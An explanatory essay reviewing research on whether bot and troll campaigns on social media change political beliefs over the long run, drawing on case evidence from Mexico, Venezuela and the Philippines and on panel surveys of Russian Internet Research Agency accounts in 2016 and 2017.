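# Do Long-Running Bot Campaigns Change a Society's Political Beliefs?

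## What automated amplification is and what a lasting effect would be

Automated amplification is the use of bots or coordinated fake accounts to make a message, person or topic look more popular on social media than it is. It is one technique of influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape what a public thinks or discusses. Governments, political parties and the firms they hire have used it for more than a decade, notably in Mexico, Venezuela and the Philippines. Researchers can count the accounts and posts at least roughly, but they have much more trouble establishing whether the posts changed people's beliefs and whether any change lasted. This is partly because "bot", "effect" and "long-run" each have several meanings.

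### The accounts

A bot is a social media account run wholly or mostly by software. The Institute of Network Cultures' essay *turing for the masses* (2018) uses the Twitter account @amrightnow to show how bots produce likes, shares and hashtags in bulk until a subject appears on a platform's list of trending topics. A troll is a person, often paid, who posts political messages or abuse under a false or hidden identity, such as an office worker who spends a shift insulting a reporter under a dozen invented names. Hybrid accounts, or cyborgs, combine automated and human posting. For example, a campaign worker might write three posts by hand each morning and leave a program to repost the candidate's speeches all night.

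Fake accounts are coordinated if they act together, whether people or software run them. Two hundred profiles with stock photographs that post the same slogan within five minutes qualify even if a different person runs each one. Coordination does not require fake accounts. *#TrendingNow* (Zhang and Ng, 2023) cites research on the 2019 Indian election that traced attempts to manipulate Twitter's trending list to 500 WhatsApp groups, a method that works as well with real supporters as with fake ones.

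Specialists disagree about which accounts count as bots. In First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'*, the automation researcher Stefano Cresci reserves "bot" for accounts that run purely on code, while Samantha Bradshaw of Oxford University complains that academics measure automation in different ways. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) built a typology in response to the confusion in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*. One team's count of bots may include thousands of hybrid accounts that another team leaves out. Estimates of exposure, meaning how much of a campaign's content a person saw or could have seen, can differ for the same reason.

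### What might change

Most people who worry about bots are thinking of opinion and vote choice, such as whether someone comes to approve of a president or switches parties. Researchers measure these with survey questions and sometimes with election returns. Public attention is a separate outcome, meaning which issues people and newsrooms are thinking about, regardless of their views on them. The standard survey measure is to ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Willingness to speak is whether people voice their views, online or in person. Trust covers confidence in elections, the news and fellow citizens, and it could fall just because people hear that bots are everywhere. Turnout is whether people vote at all.

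A bot campaign can change political behaviour without changing beliefs. Abuse aimed at a journalist, for example, may silence the journalist's readers without persuading anyone. Turnout may also respond on a different timetable from opinion. In a study of the 1940 American presidential election, two out of three non-voters had told interviewers early in the election campaign that they did not intend to vote. A last-minute bot campaign therefore has little opportunity to keep people at home, and one that runs for years has more.

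### How amplification could act

The simplest way a post can change beliefs is direct persuasion. It gives a reason or stirs a feeling, and the reader's view shifts. This only works if the post reaches someone who pays attention and does not already agree.

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, even without any argument for it, an effect psychologists call illusory truth. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people read that ease as a sign that the statement is right. Bots can easily repeat a claim many times, but the same person has to encounter it more than once, so a campaign's total number of posts is a poor guide to how large this effect could be.

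A false impression of popularity affects what people think others believe. A reader who sees forty thousand likes under a slogan may conclude that most of the country agrees with it, and may then move towards the apparent majority view or keep quiet. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called the second response the spiral of silence. People who believe their view is unpopular stop voicing it, which makes it look even less popular, and this can happen without anyone changing their mind.

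The remaining route is agenda-setting, or changing which issues people and newsrooms attend to rather than what they think of them. Bots push a hashtag onto the trending list, a reporter writes about it, and people who have never used Twitter hear about it on the radio. Zhang and Ng describe a hit-and-run version in which operators post a keyword in bulk and the platform's algorithm still registers the spike after the posts are gone. Hardly anyone reads the posts in that case, but the public sees the topic listed as if it were popular.

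### Three meanings of "long-run"

An effect may simply persist. Researchers measure persistence by retention, the share of an initial effect that remains after a stated time. If a burst of posts raises support for a planned dam by 4 points and 1 point remains a month later, one-month retention is 25 percent.

Small effects may also add up. Suppose each month of a campaign adds *e* points of support and a fraction *r* of whatever has accumulated survives to the next month. After *n* months the total is

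*e* + *er* + *er*² + … + *er*ⁿ⁻¹ = *e*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

Suppose the monthly effect, *e*, is 0.2 points, far too small for an ordinary poll to detect. If half of the effect survives each month, the total levels off at 0.4 points however long the campaign runs. If 95 percent survives, the total reaches about 3.4 points after three years and approaches 4. Whether small effects add up over years therefore depends on how much of each one lasts. The formula may also overstate the total because it assumes that every month of the campaign has the same effect, when the people most open to the message may have changed their minds early on.

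Finally, a campaign may change institutions or norms in ways that outlast it. For example, abuse could drive reporters out of the profession and lead a newspaper to close. Rival parties could come to regard a troll team as a normal campaign expense. A temporary two-point lead could win an election for a party that then rewrites the media law. Even if every voter's opinion later returned to where it began, these changes could remain, and an opinion poll a year later would not detect them.

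### Two research traditions

Long before social media, researchers had reached two seemingly different conclusions about how much the press and radio influenced people. One, known as minimal effects, was that political messages rarely change many people's votes or settled opinions. This line of research began in Erie County, Ohio, in 1940. *Erie County Study, 1940* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 1984), the archived record of the survey, describes four groups of about 600 people each. Interviewers returned to one group every month from May to November and to each of the other three only once. The three comparison groups tested whether repeated interviewing itself changed votes, and *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur) reports that it made little difference.

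The interviewers measured vote intention. Joseph Klapper's encyclopedia article on effects in *Communication, Mass* reports that 53 percent voted as they had said they would in May, before the parties had chosen their candidates, and fewer than 10 percent converted to the other side. Lowery and De Fleur add that 28 percent settled on a candidate late, 15 percent wavered and came back, and 8 percent changed parties. Social status, religion and rural or urban residence alone predicted much of how people voted. Of the voters these traits marked as most strongly Republican, 74 percent voted Republican, and of those marked as most strongly Democratic, 83 percent voted Democratic.

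Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, estimated that reinforcement of existing views was about ten times as common as conversion in 1940, though the percentages above imply a ratio closer to six or seven to one. A 1948 study in Elmira, New York, found a ratio of nine to one. Klapper argued that reinforcement is more common because people choose sympathetic material, remember it better and misread hostile material as friendly, and because their families and friends help keep their views from changing. His 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*, made the argument famous. Colin Seymour-Ure (1996), in *Speaking Volumes*, recalls it as one of the few works a lecturer on politics and the media could assign in the mid-1960s.

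Klapper attached conditions to his findings that later summaries tend to drop, and they matter for bots. He held that reinforcement is itself an important effect, since it strengthens people's resolve and brings back those who have drifted away. His finding of stability applied where the media carried both sides of an issue. On new issues, where people had no opinion to protect, he thought the media extremely effective, citing how quickly Americans formed a view of Fidel Castro. The 1957 paper dealt with short campaigns and set long-range change aside, and the encyclopedia article warned against casually generalising from the United States to countries with differently organised media. Papacharissi similarly reads the 1960 book as pointing towards indirect and long-term effects. In *Mass Communication Research* (1963), Klapper, then a research director at the broadcaster CBS, complained that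 the field had spent too long on yes-or-no questions about whether an effect occurs. Most of his claims therefore do not cover a years-long, one-sided online campaign outside the United States on issues that its organisers partly invent.

The Erie County design was also limited because everyone in the county lived through the same campaign, which left no unexposed group for comparison. The political scientist Larry Bartels has pointed out that when opposing campaigners are about equally good, much of their effort has no visible effect because each side offsets the other. Votes could therefore stay stable either because neither campaign worked or because both did.

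The agenda-setting tradition took its name from a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. They ranked the issues that voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, called most important during the 1968 presidential campaign and the issues that the news media covered most, and found that the two rankings matched closely. McCombs later reported that most comparisons of this kind yield correlations of +0.50 or better, where 0 means no relation and +1 a perfect match. He also reported a correlation of +0.78 between news magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question across the 1960s.

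They did not measure votes, so a voter whose choice never changed in 1968 could still have learned from the news which issues the election was about. Their evidence is weaker than the size of the correlations suggests, because wars and riots put issues into newspapers and into people's minds at the same time. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) judged the earlier evidence mixed and turned to experiments in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*.

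### Why seeing bots and agreeing with them proves little

Suppose a polling firm asks 2,000 people about the dam. Of the 800 who saw many posts from bots, 60 percent support it, compared with 40 percent of the 1,200 who saw few. The bots may not have caused this 20-point gap, because they post under the messages of the dam's backers, and people who follow those backers already liked the dam. Some other factor could also lead people both to see more bot posts and to support the dam. For example, construction workers who want the jobs may also spend their evenings online.

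Real audiences sort themselves in this way. Klapper cites a small study of a Republican telecast just before an American election. Its audience had twice as many Republicans as Democrats, and it changed the vote intention of one of the hundred or so respondents. A researcher who only compared viewers with non-viewers would have found a wide political gap, almost none of which the programme had caused.

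In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who sees the posts, so the two groups differ only by luck. No one can do that with a government's campaign across a whole country for five years. A natural experiment is the next best thing: an outside event that changes exposure for some people or at some moment, much as a trial would. Imagine that the bots worked only in the online groups of the northern province, and that one night the platform deleted them all for reasons unconnected with the dam. Six weeks later, support in the north has fallen from 54 to 51 percent. Opinion may have been slipping everywhere, so the researchers also look at the south, where support went from 47 to 46. The difference-in-differences is the change in the affected group minus the change in the unaffected one:

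(51 − 54) − (46 − 47) = −2.

By this estimate, the bots had been raising support by about 2 points. The north's higher initial support for the dam doesn't affect the result, because the method compares only changes. The estimate assumes that support in the north would have changed as it did in the south had the bots stayed. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually look at whether support in the two provinces moved together in the months before. A flood in the north that same week would invalidate the comparison, because it could also change support for the dam.

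Such a design also misses lasting effects, because deleting bots reveals only the support that depended on fresh posts. If the campaign had permanently convinced northerners two years earlier, their support would not fall after the deletion, and the estimate would be zero.

### Percentage points and standard deviations

The 2 in that example is in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40 to 42 percent is 2 percentage points but a 5 percent increase, and press accounts often confuse the two.

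Many studies can't report a change in the percentage of people who hold a view, because they ask people to rate a politician from 0 to 100 or to rank a list. Researchers instead divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If ratings typically lie about 25 points from the average, a campaign that raises them by 2.5 points has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. As a rough conversion, if opinion follows a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises one side's share by about 4 percentage points. If the split is already 90 to 10, the same shift changes the shares by less than 2 points.

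Effects measured in standard deviations can look comparable when they may not be. Zhang and Ng asked 331 students at an American university to rank seven trending topics. Some had first seen Twitter's ranking and the number of tweets on each topic, and the rest saw only the topics. Among students given American topics, seeing the ranking brought their own order closer to Twitter's by 1.07 standard deviations when they judged what mattered to Twitter users, by 0.74 for the general public and by 0.28 for themselves. The 1.07 is far larger than modern estimates of political persuasion, but the students had just had to recall Twitter's list and had then looked at it again, so it partly measures memory. The 0.28 comes closest to measuring a change in what people themselves care about, and with 161 students it is barely distinguishable from chance.

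## Counts of posts and accounts: Mexico, Venezuela and the Philippines

Most of the evidence on bot campaigns in Mexico, Venezuela and the Philippines consists of counts of the accounts that took part, their posts, and the people they promoted or attacked. These counts depend on how the researchers decided which accounts were bots or paid posters. Platforms rarely show outsiders the records that would settle this, so researchers mostly judge accounts by their public activity.

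### How researchers identify bots

Several of the Mexican and Venezuelan counts come from BotOrNot, a Twitter bot-detection program that its makers at Indiana University later renamed Botometer. They trained it on a large set of accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". It uses more than 1,000 features, such as when an account posts, the words it uses and the age of the accounts it interacts with. The program gives any new account a score, originally from 0 to 1, and the researcher chooses the cut-off above which an account counts as a bot. A higher cut-off reduces the number of people wrongly counted as bots but misses more bots.

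In tests on labelled accounts the program had an "area under the curve" of 94 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human 94 times in 100. The share of flagged accounts that are bots is a different figure, which depends on how common bots are. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of people. Among 10,000 accounts, 200 of them bots, it flags 180 bots and 490 people, so nearly three in four flagged accounts are human. If 2,000 of the 10,000 are bots, it flags 1,800 bots and 400 people, so more than four in five flagged accounts are bots. Small bot counts are therefore the least reliable, since a detector that wrongly flags 4 percent of people will flag 4 percent of the accounts on a hashtag that has no bots.

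Those error rates are invented for the example. The two Mexican studies that used BotOrNot did not measure its real error rates on Spanish-speaking accounts, and the program was trained on English-speaking ones. It is also more likely to misclassify some accounts than others, such as a newspaper that schedules its posts or a party volunteer who reposts the leader's speeches all evening, because both look automated.

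Some researchers look instead at the app that sent each post, since certain apps exist only to automate posting. This method gives few false alarms but misses any bot that uses an ordinary app. Platforms have better information, such as the IP addresses accounts log in from. The accounts that Twitter removed for coordination are probably stronger evidence than a bot score, although outsiders can't check much of the company's reasoning.

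### Mexico

Peñabots is the nickname for automated accounts that first appeared in 2012 to promote Enrique Peña Nieto in the presidential election he won. VICE's *How Mexican Twitter Bots Shut Down Dissent* describes their later use, based on a talk that the writer Erin Gallagher gave at a hacker camp in Germany in 2015. In December 2014, near the end of a large march in Mexico City, an anonymous user posted a map of where the police had gathered, with the hashtag #RompeElMiedo ("break the fear"), which journalists and activists used to document abuses. Bots filled the hashtag with spam 20 to 30 minutes later, and arrests and beatings followed. Gallagher acknowledged that the police might have beaten the marchers even without the spam.

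Two months later police attacked a teachers' protest in Acapulco, and pictures of the injuries spread widely. Two hashtags with no political content, meaning "I'm a lover of" and "where do I sign for", then climbed the trending list until #Acapulco dropped off it. Gallagher estimated that there were more than 75,000 bots and that they pushed two or three such fake trends a day. She gave the total at a conference, and VICE does not explain how she reached it. The article also does not establish who ran the accounts, though their targets suggest it was someone on the president's side.

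The best-documented Mexican case began on 7 November 2014, when the attorney general said "Ya me cansé" ("I am tired") near the end of a press conference about 43 students from a teacher-training college in Ayotzinapa who had disappeared in September. The hashtag #YaMeCanse drew more than 2 million tweets in a month, with a peak of 500,000 on 21 November. Accounts that did little but repeat the hashtag then flooded it, so people trying to follow the protest had trouble finding one another. Protesters moved to #YaMeCanse2, but spam flooded that too, and they kept switching to new hashtags until they reached #YaMeCanse25.

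Suárez-Serrato, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *On the influence of social bots in online protests*, ran BotOrNot on accounts that had used the first five hashtags. Activists had saved 152,757 tweets from 28,159 accounts, in short bursts as each hashtag was taking off. Based on the timing of their posts, 4 to 5 percent of the accounts scored above 0.65 and counted as likely bots. Among the 14,756 accounts on the first hashtag, the program flagged 610 as likely bots by timing, 340 by contacts and 162 by the emotional tone of their words. The low figure for tone is unsurprising, since the program had learned tone from English. A further 10 to 14 percent of the accounts no longer existed when the researchers looked them up. The researchers suspected that many of these had been bots and treated their counts as lower bounds.

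Bots were probably present, although a result of 4 percent could in principle be all false alarms. When the researchers plotted two kinds of feature together, the high scores formed a separate cluster well away from the main group. The scores of ordinary people whom the program misjudged would be more likely to trail off gradually. The effect of the bots is less certain. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues wrote in the paper's summary that bots played a "critical role" in disrupting the protest, but their analysis is evidence only that bots were there. They called their findings preliminary and left it to later work to test whether bursts of bot tweets came before the moves to new hashtags. The long series of hashtags is some evidence of disruption, because people seldom abandon a busy hashtag for no reason. It also shows that the protesters managed to regroup many times.

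A second Mexican study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In May 2015 Mexican forces raided a ranch at Tanhuato, Michoacán, and in August 2016 the National Human Rights Commission reported that they had arbitrarily executed at least 22 civilians. Velázquez, Yazdani and Suárez-Serrato (2017), in *Socialbots Supporting Human Rights*, collected 20,854 tweets with the hashtag #Tanhuato over the following days. They had followed more than 20 topics on Mexican Twitter that year and chose this one because it had by far the most bot activity. BotOrNot flagged 1,803 accounts as bots, and these had written about 20 percent of the tweets. Most of them spread the commission's report, in calmer language than the human users, and people reposted them 1,450 times.

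The flagged accounts that people reposted most were news organisations, including Pictoline, Animal Político and CNN's Spanish service. Pictoline and Animal Político alone received more than 1,200 retweets, most of the total for all the flagged accounts. Velázquez and colleagues describe these outlets as "formal news bots", and they may well have used scheduling software, but the finding that bots helped the report to spread largely means that news outlets covered it. Most of the other flagged accounts were at the edge of the network, and hardly anyone reposted them. The two Mexican studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, since the #Tanhuato accounts were mostly not a hidden campaign. Their case also shows that a bot score can't be used to determine what an account is for.

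By 2018, more than one party in Mexico could buy fake popularity. *#ElectionWatch* (2018), an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examines a firm named Victory Lab. Its 29-year-old owner, Carlos Merlo, called himself the "king of fake news". To show a BuzzFeed reporter what he could do, he made the firm's slogan trend, and it reached fourth place in Mexico within two hours. DFRLab found just over 4,000 tweets of the slogan from 213 accounts, or about 20 per account, while ordinary users of a hashtag average about two.

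DFRLab then found that the same accounts had promoted a candidate for governor of Veracruz from Morena, the party of the presidential front-runner Andrés Manuel López Obrador. They had also attacked López Obrador over a pair of supposedly extravagant shoes, and his conservative rival Ricardo Anaya over falling polls. The operations were small, and none used more than a few hundred accounts. The Veracruz hashtag had 233 mentions from about nine accounts. DFRLab inferred from the shared accounts that politicians had paid for the work, but it presented no contracts or invoices.

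Forelle, Howard and colleagues (2015), in *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela*, cite a press report that one Mexican party paid a marketing company close to $80,000 for 22 trending topics, or roughly $3,600 each.

### Venezuela

In Venezuela, President Hugo Chávez opened a Twitter account in 2010, and his officials publicly urged supporters to create accounts and spread the government's messages. Nicolás Maduro succeeded him in 2013, and that year Twitter closed a set of bots that retweeted Maduro.

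Maduro faced mass protests from February to May 2014. *La Salida* ("the exit"), a movement that wanted him out of office, blocked streets in Caracas, and at least 40 people died. *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets* (2018) covers more than 100,000 tweets by 121 members of the National Assembly, 65 from the ruling party's side and 56 from the opposition. A program sorted the words into topics, and the study scored each side daily on how widely its tweets ranged. The score is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the day's text on each topic. It is 0 if all the text is on one topic, 2 if the text is split evenly among four, and 3 if it is split evenly among eight.

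When the protests began, the ruling party's tweets spread over more topics than before and the opposition's over fewer. Ruling-party legislators also began to use long slogan hashtags, such as one that accused the foreign press of attacking Venezuela. The pattern fits a strategy of changing the subject to make the protests look like one conversation among many. It ended sooner than the theory predicted, and the ruling party was back to its earlier range of topics by about 10 April. These were named politicians rather than bots, and the intention to distract is an inference, since a legislator who tweeted about housing because the government was building houses would produce the same score.

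Governments elsewhere have used similar methods. In 2017 King, Pan and Roberts found that the Chinese government responds to online criticism by changing the subject and praising the regime instead of addressing the critics' arguments. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues cite a report that spam swamped Twitter discussion of political protests in Russia some years before #YaMeCanse.

Forelle and colleagues looked for bots in Venezuela from January to May 2015. They took the most retweeted posts of each of four ruling-party politicians and two opposition leaders and recorded which app had sent each of 205,077 retweets. They counted retweets sent through automation services as bot activity, and these made up about 2 percent of the total.

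| Politician | Side | Retweets from bot platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Tareck El Aissami | Government | 0.4% |
| Henrique Capriles | Moderate opposition | 0.5% |
| Diosdado Cabello | Government | 0.7% |
| Luis López | Government | 1.9% |
| Nicolás Maduro | Government | 2.0% |
| Leopoldo López | Radical opposition | 4.4% |

Forelle and colleagues give a figure of almost 7 percent for Leopoldo López in the paper's text, but in the summary they say only that bots made less than 10 percent of all retweets. On any of these figures, the heaviest use of bots was on behalf of López, who was in prison while his wife and supporters ran his account. Many of the bots presented themselves as local branches of his party, Voluntad Popular, which Forelle and colleagues thought looked like the party's own media strategy. The bots mostly publicised leaders' events and foreign contacts and seldom attacked anyone.

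The finding has two important limits. The researchers chose a period without an election or a major crisis, and warned that either might change the result. Their method also counted anyone who retweeted Maduro by hand from a phone as human, including anyone the government had paid to do it. The second limit is serious because the government's system relied heavily on people.

@Tuiteros_Vzla was the hub of that system. The account dates from November 2015 and once linked to a website belonging to the ruling party. DFRLab's *#InfluenceForSale* describes the daily routine in early 2019. The communications ministry announced a hashtag, @Tuiteros_Vzla repeated it, state television showed it on screen, and the account named the users who had promoted it most. Some of them also received money through a digital wallet linked to the *Carnet de la Patria*, the card Venezuelans use to receive social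 aid. One user reported a weekly second prize of 350,000 bolívars in 2018, worth about 50 US cents on the black market but nearly a third of the monthly minimum wage. About 5,000 people received a reward in a single week.

The daily hashtags appeared in 2.6 million tweets in the month to 9 January 2019, and almost all of the hashtags DFRLab checked made a trending list at least once. In a sample of this traffic, 57.9 percent scored 0.87 or higher on a bot detector, with a margin of error of 5 points. Interviews with participants nevertheless make it doubtful that software ran most of the accounts.

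Recabarren, Carbunar and colleagues, in *Strategies and Vulnerabilities of Participants in Venezuelan Influence Operations*, interviewed 19 people who promoted political content online, 14 for the government and five for the opposition. Twelve said they had received some reward, though for three of them it was closer to coercion. Two of the three were on the government payroll and had to post as part of the job, and the third depended on the state for medical help. Most posted under their own names, which fits a scheme that pays only registered Twitter accounts, so they were neither bots nor trolls. Yet the awards went to people who posted around 50 tweets and at least 300 retweets a day. A detector based on timing and the share of reposts would have trouble distinguishing such a person from a program.

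The interviewees were not a random sample. The researchers wrote to 2,843 accounts, of which 99 replied and 19 gave an interview, and people with something to hide presumably declined. The interviews show that the government's campaign included paid volunteers and pressured employees, but not in what proportion.

In January 2019 Twitter published 8 million tweets from 1,196 Venezuelan accounts that it had removed for taking part in a state-backed campaign aimed at the domestic public. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* attributes at least 4,000 of these tweets to a ruling-party app that automatically retweeted Maduro from a supporter's account. It was the first confirmed case of a governing party building such an app, but 4,000 tweets is only about 0.05 percent of the archive. Commercial scheduling services accounted for more of the automation. The most popular of the removed accounts had over half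 a million followers and belonged to an organisation that trained supporters in online propaganda.

Caracas Chronicles' *Why Twitter Suspended 277 Chavista Accounts* puts the January 2019 total at 1,960 accounts and adds two later removals, of 33 accounts that June and 277 in December 2021. These numbers look small beside the traffic. Probox, a group that monitors Venezuelan social media, counted 8.9 million tweets on 125 political and social trends in November 2021. The government's side produced 95 of the trends and 78 percent of the tweets. Probox also found 45,316 possible bots, 83 percent of them on government hashtags. In 2015 the opposition appeared to be the heavier user of bots. Some of the reversal may be real, since the reward scheme developed between the two counts, but the counts also use very different definitions of a bot.

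US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and took him to New York, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026). His former vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, is now acting president. On 29 October 2026 she promised elections but set no date, as MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reported. Rodríguez helped to build the campaign as communications minister by inviting pro-government tweeters to join a national database, according to a 2014 press report cited by DFRLab.

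### The Philippines

Bots feature less in descriptions of the Philippine campaigns, which grew out of the advertising business. Six strategists, five anonymous influencers and nine operators of fake accounts described the work in interviews between December 2016 and December 2017. The strategists worked in advertising or public relations and took on politicians as a sideline. They hired influencers who ran joke or inspirational pages with 50,000 to 2 million followers and could slip in political messages. Below them, operators of fake accounts liked, shared and commented to give the impression of a crowd. Some were junior staff in politicians' offices who got no extra pay.

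The strategists mostly avoided bots, which they thought were easy to spot and unable to motivate real supporters. They aimed to get a topic trending, draw press coverage and prompt enthusiastic people to post without pay. One influencer who managed others estimated that a candidate's sincere fans wrote 30 to 50 posts a day, while paid posters wrote about five. Clients came from across the political spectrum. The researchers began with their own contacts in the advertising industry, who introduced them to lower-level staff. People who sell influence have reason to exaggerate it, so the interviews are better evidence of how the trade worked than of its size or effectiveness.

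In *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections*, Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the size of these operations. Rodrigo Duterte, president from 2016, had built a network of friendly Facebook accounts and employed social media workers in government offices. Facebook removed part of the network in 2020. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had his own networks, which portrayed his father's dictatorship favorably. In 2022 Marcos ran for president with Duterte's daughter Sara as his running mate. The combined Duterte and Marcos networks dominated online discussion of the election, and both candidates won.

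Gaw and colleagues scored influencers on 18 signs of covert campaigning, drawn from their connections, posting behaviour and content. They found 1,425 accounts with several of these signs: 587 on YouTube, 544 on TikTok, 207 on Facebook and 87 on Twitter. Research that looked only at Twitter, as nearly all the Mexican and Venezuelan work did, would have missed 94 percent of them. Most of these accounts belong to real people with real audiences, so the total can't be compared with a count of bots.

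Gaw and colleagues estimate that candidates for president and vice president spent 600 million to 1.5 billion pesos, or about $10.9 million to $27 million, on these accounts. The lower figure assumes that some influencers were on a retainer, and the upper one that clients paid by the post. The average is $7,600 to $19,000 per account. The estimate excludes volunteers' labour and what influencers earned from the platforms. It also assumes that influencers who behaved as if they had been paid were paid. Gaw and colleagues could not check this against contracts, because the trade does not use them, and prices varied with an influencer's standing and willingness to change sides.

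### Who saw the posts, and what changed

Counts of posts measure what campaigners did, and the audience may have been much smaller than the numbers suggest. Mexico had just over 7 million Twitter users in 2014, in a population of about 120 million. Forelle and colleagues report that about 14 percent of Venezuela's internet users were on Twitter, and describe them as urban, wealthy, young and politically engaged. People like that tend to have settled opinions already. Follower numbers are also only a rough guide to audience. Nine of the 19 people whom Recabarren and colleagues interviewed had more than 10,000 followers, but when the researchers ran samples of each person's followers through Botometer, between 2 and 44 percent looked like accounts bought to inflate the total.

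Trending lists reach more people than any single post, but none of these studies recorded how many people looked at a list or read the posts under a hashtag. Nearly all of the Venezuelan government's hashtags trended at some point, but DFRLab found only one official hashtag among the country's top trends for the first full week of January 2019.

Bot campaigns tend to intensify when politics does, which makes it hard to work out their effects from the counts. DFRLab found that 91 of the Venezuelan accounts Twitter removed were created on a single day in March 2016, when tens of thousands of Maduro's supporters were demonstrating against US sanctions. If his approval had risen that week, the new accounts, the demonstrations and anger at the sanctions would all have been possible causes. A researcher who simply compared monthly bot posts with monthly polls would credit the bots with the effects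 of whatever had prompted their owners to act.

The political outcomes also don't show whether the campaigns worked. Marcos, who had the larger online operation, won in 2022. Venezuela's government had dominated Twitter for years, yet a large majority still opposed it, according to Recabarren and colleagues. The Mexican presidential candidate whose shoes Victory Lab's accounts mocked won his election in July 2018. But Marcos might have won without the online operation, and Maduro might have been even less popular without his tweeters. The Venezuelan campaign may also never have been meant to win over opponents. DFRLab thought it was useful mainly for holding existing supporters together and giving foreigners an exaggerated idea of the government's support. Prices aren't better evidence, because they show only that clients expected to gain something. A politician may pay for a trending hashtag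 to impress donors or a party leader, even if it changes no voter's mind.

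## Surveys: did people who saw more of a campaign change more?

Researchers can study whether posts change minds by interviewing the same people before and after a campaign and recording which of its posts reached them in between. Two American teams have done this for the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Most of its accounts were trolls rather than bots, but the method works for either.

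### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 presidential election. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them three times, first in April, before the parties had settled on their candidates, and last at the end of October. After the election it asked them how they had voted. The researchers looked up whom each respondent followed and collected everything those accounts had posted or reposted in the previous eight months, 1.2 billion posts in all. They then picked out the posts by accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

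About 63 percent of the respondents had at least one such post in their feeds. That share of all American Twitter users would be about 32 million people. But one percent of the respondents, about 15 people, received 70 percent of the Russian posts, and 10 percent received 98 percent. The paper's totals imply that those 15 people averaged well over 100 Russian posts a day, while everyone else averaged less than one. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median respondent received no Russian posts that month.

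People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Few of them followed a Russian account, and most of the posts reached them because someone they followed had reposted them. The posts therefore went mainly to people already likely to vote for Donald Trump. Eady and colleagues found no similar concentration among strong Democrats, although one of the agency's suspected aims was to turn disappointed supporters of Bernie Sanders against Hillary Clinton.

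Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 on eight issues, such as a border wall with Mexico, and rated their general ideology. They also placed Clinton and Trump on the same scales, and Eady and colleagues treated the distance between the two candidates as perceived polarisation, which made 18 outcomes in total. For each outcome, the researchers tested whether people who received more Russian posts changed their answers more between April and October. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the influence of anything fixed about them, such as having always been conservative.

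The researchers ran every test twice, once using the number of posts that reached each person and once using only whether any did. Two of the 36 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither indicated more polarisation. The typical association was about 0.05 standard deviations for issue positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation.

Because a study can miss a real effect, Eady and colleagues also calculated how large a link their data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is fairly loose, since it still allows a shift of about 8 percentage points in an evenly split public. The paper cites a large field experiment on issue advertisements that found effects of about 0.01 standard deviations, so a campaign ten times as effective as those advertisements could have escaped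 detection.

The result for votes is more precise. The researchers gave a respondent +1 for moving from preferring Clinton in April to voting for Trump, −1 for the opposite move and 0 for no change. They used the link between this score and exposure to predict how people would have voted with no Russian posts. The posts' estimated contribution to Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to +0.78. The estimate was −0.4 with each of two other measures of voting preference, one of which counted abstaining or choosing a third party.

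These figures rule out a gain for Trump of more than about 0.8 points among Twitter users. Only about 21 percent of American adults used Twitter in 2016, so if the posts influenced nobody else, they could not have added as much as 0.2 points to his national vote.

The scoring makes it hard to detect a gain for Trump among the people who received most of the posts. A strong Republican who already preferred Trump in April could score only 0 or −1, which may help explain why the estimates are slightly negative. The study also cannot show what the same posts would have done to undecided voters, who received few of them. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the result might have been different if the posts had reached other people.

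### Contact with trolls in 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) had earlier reached a similar result with a smaller group in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*. In October 2017 and again in November, they interviewed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter gave them the identities of 4,256 of the agency's troll accounts. Respondents counted as having had contact if they had followed a troll, liked or reposted a troll's post, liked a post that mentioned a troll, or followed someone who mentioned one. About 19 percent had done so at some point. Trolls accounted for only 0.1 percent of these people's likes, mentions and reposts.

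Only 44 people had their first contact between the two interviews, so only they provided a clean before-and-after comparison. The researchers compared them with 1,106 people who had had no contact, using six measures: two of hostility to the other party, two of ideology, the number of political accounts a person followed and the share of those accounts on the person's own side. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the six. But with only 44 people in one group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 standard deviations before any statistical adjustment, so the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

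Bail and colleagues also looked for changes over a longer period. Between February 2016 and April 2018, YouGov had asked nearly all of the same people at various times to place themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. The 213 people who had contact with trolls in that period did not become more extreme than the 1,017 who had none, and neither did the 67 who had contact at least three times. This extends the evidence to about two years, although a five-point scale will miss small changes, and few people change how they label themselves politically.

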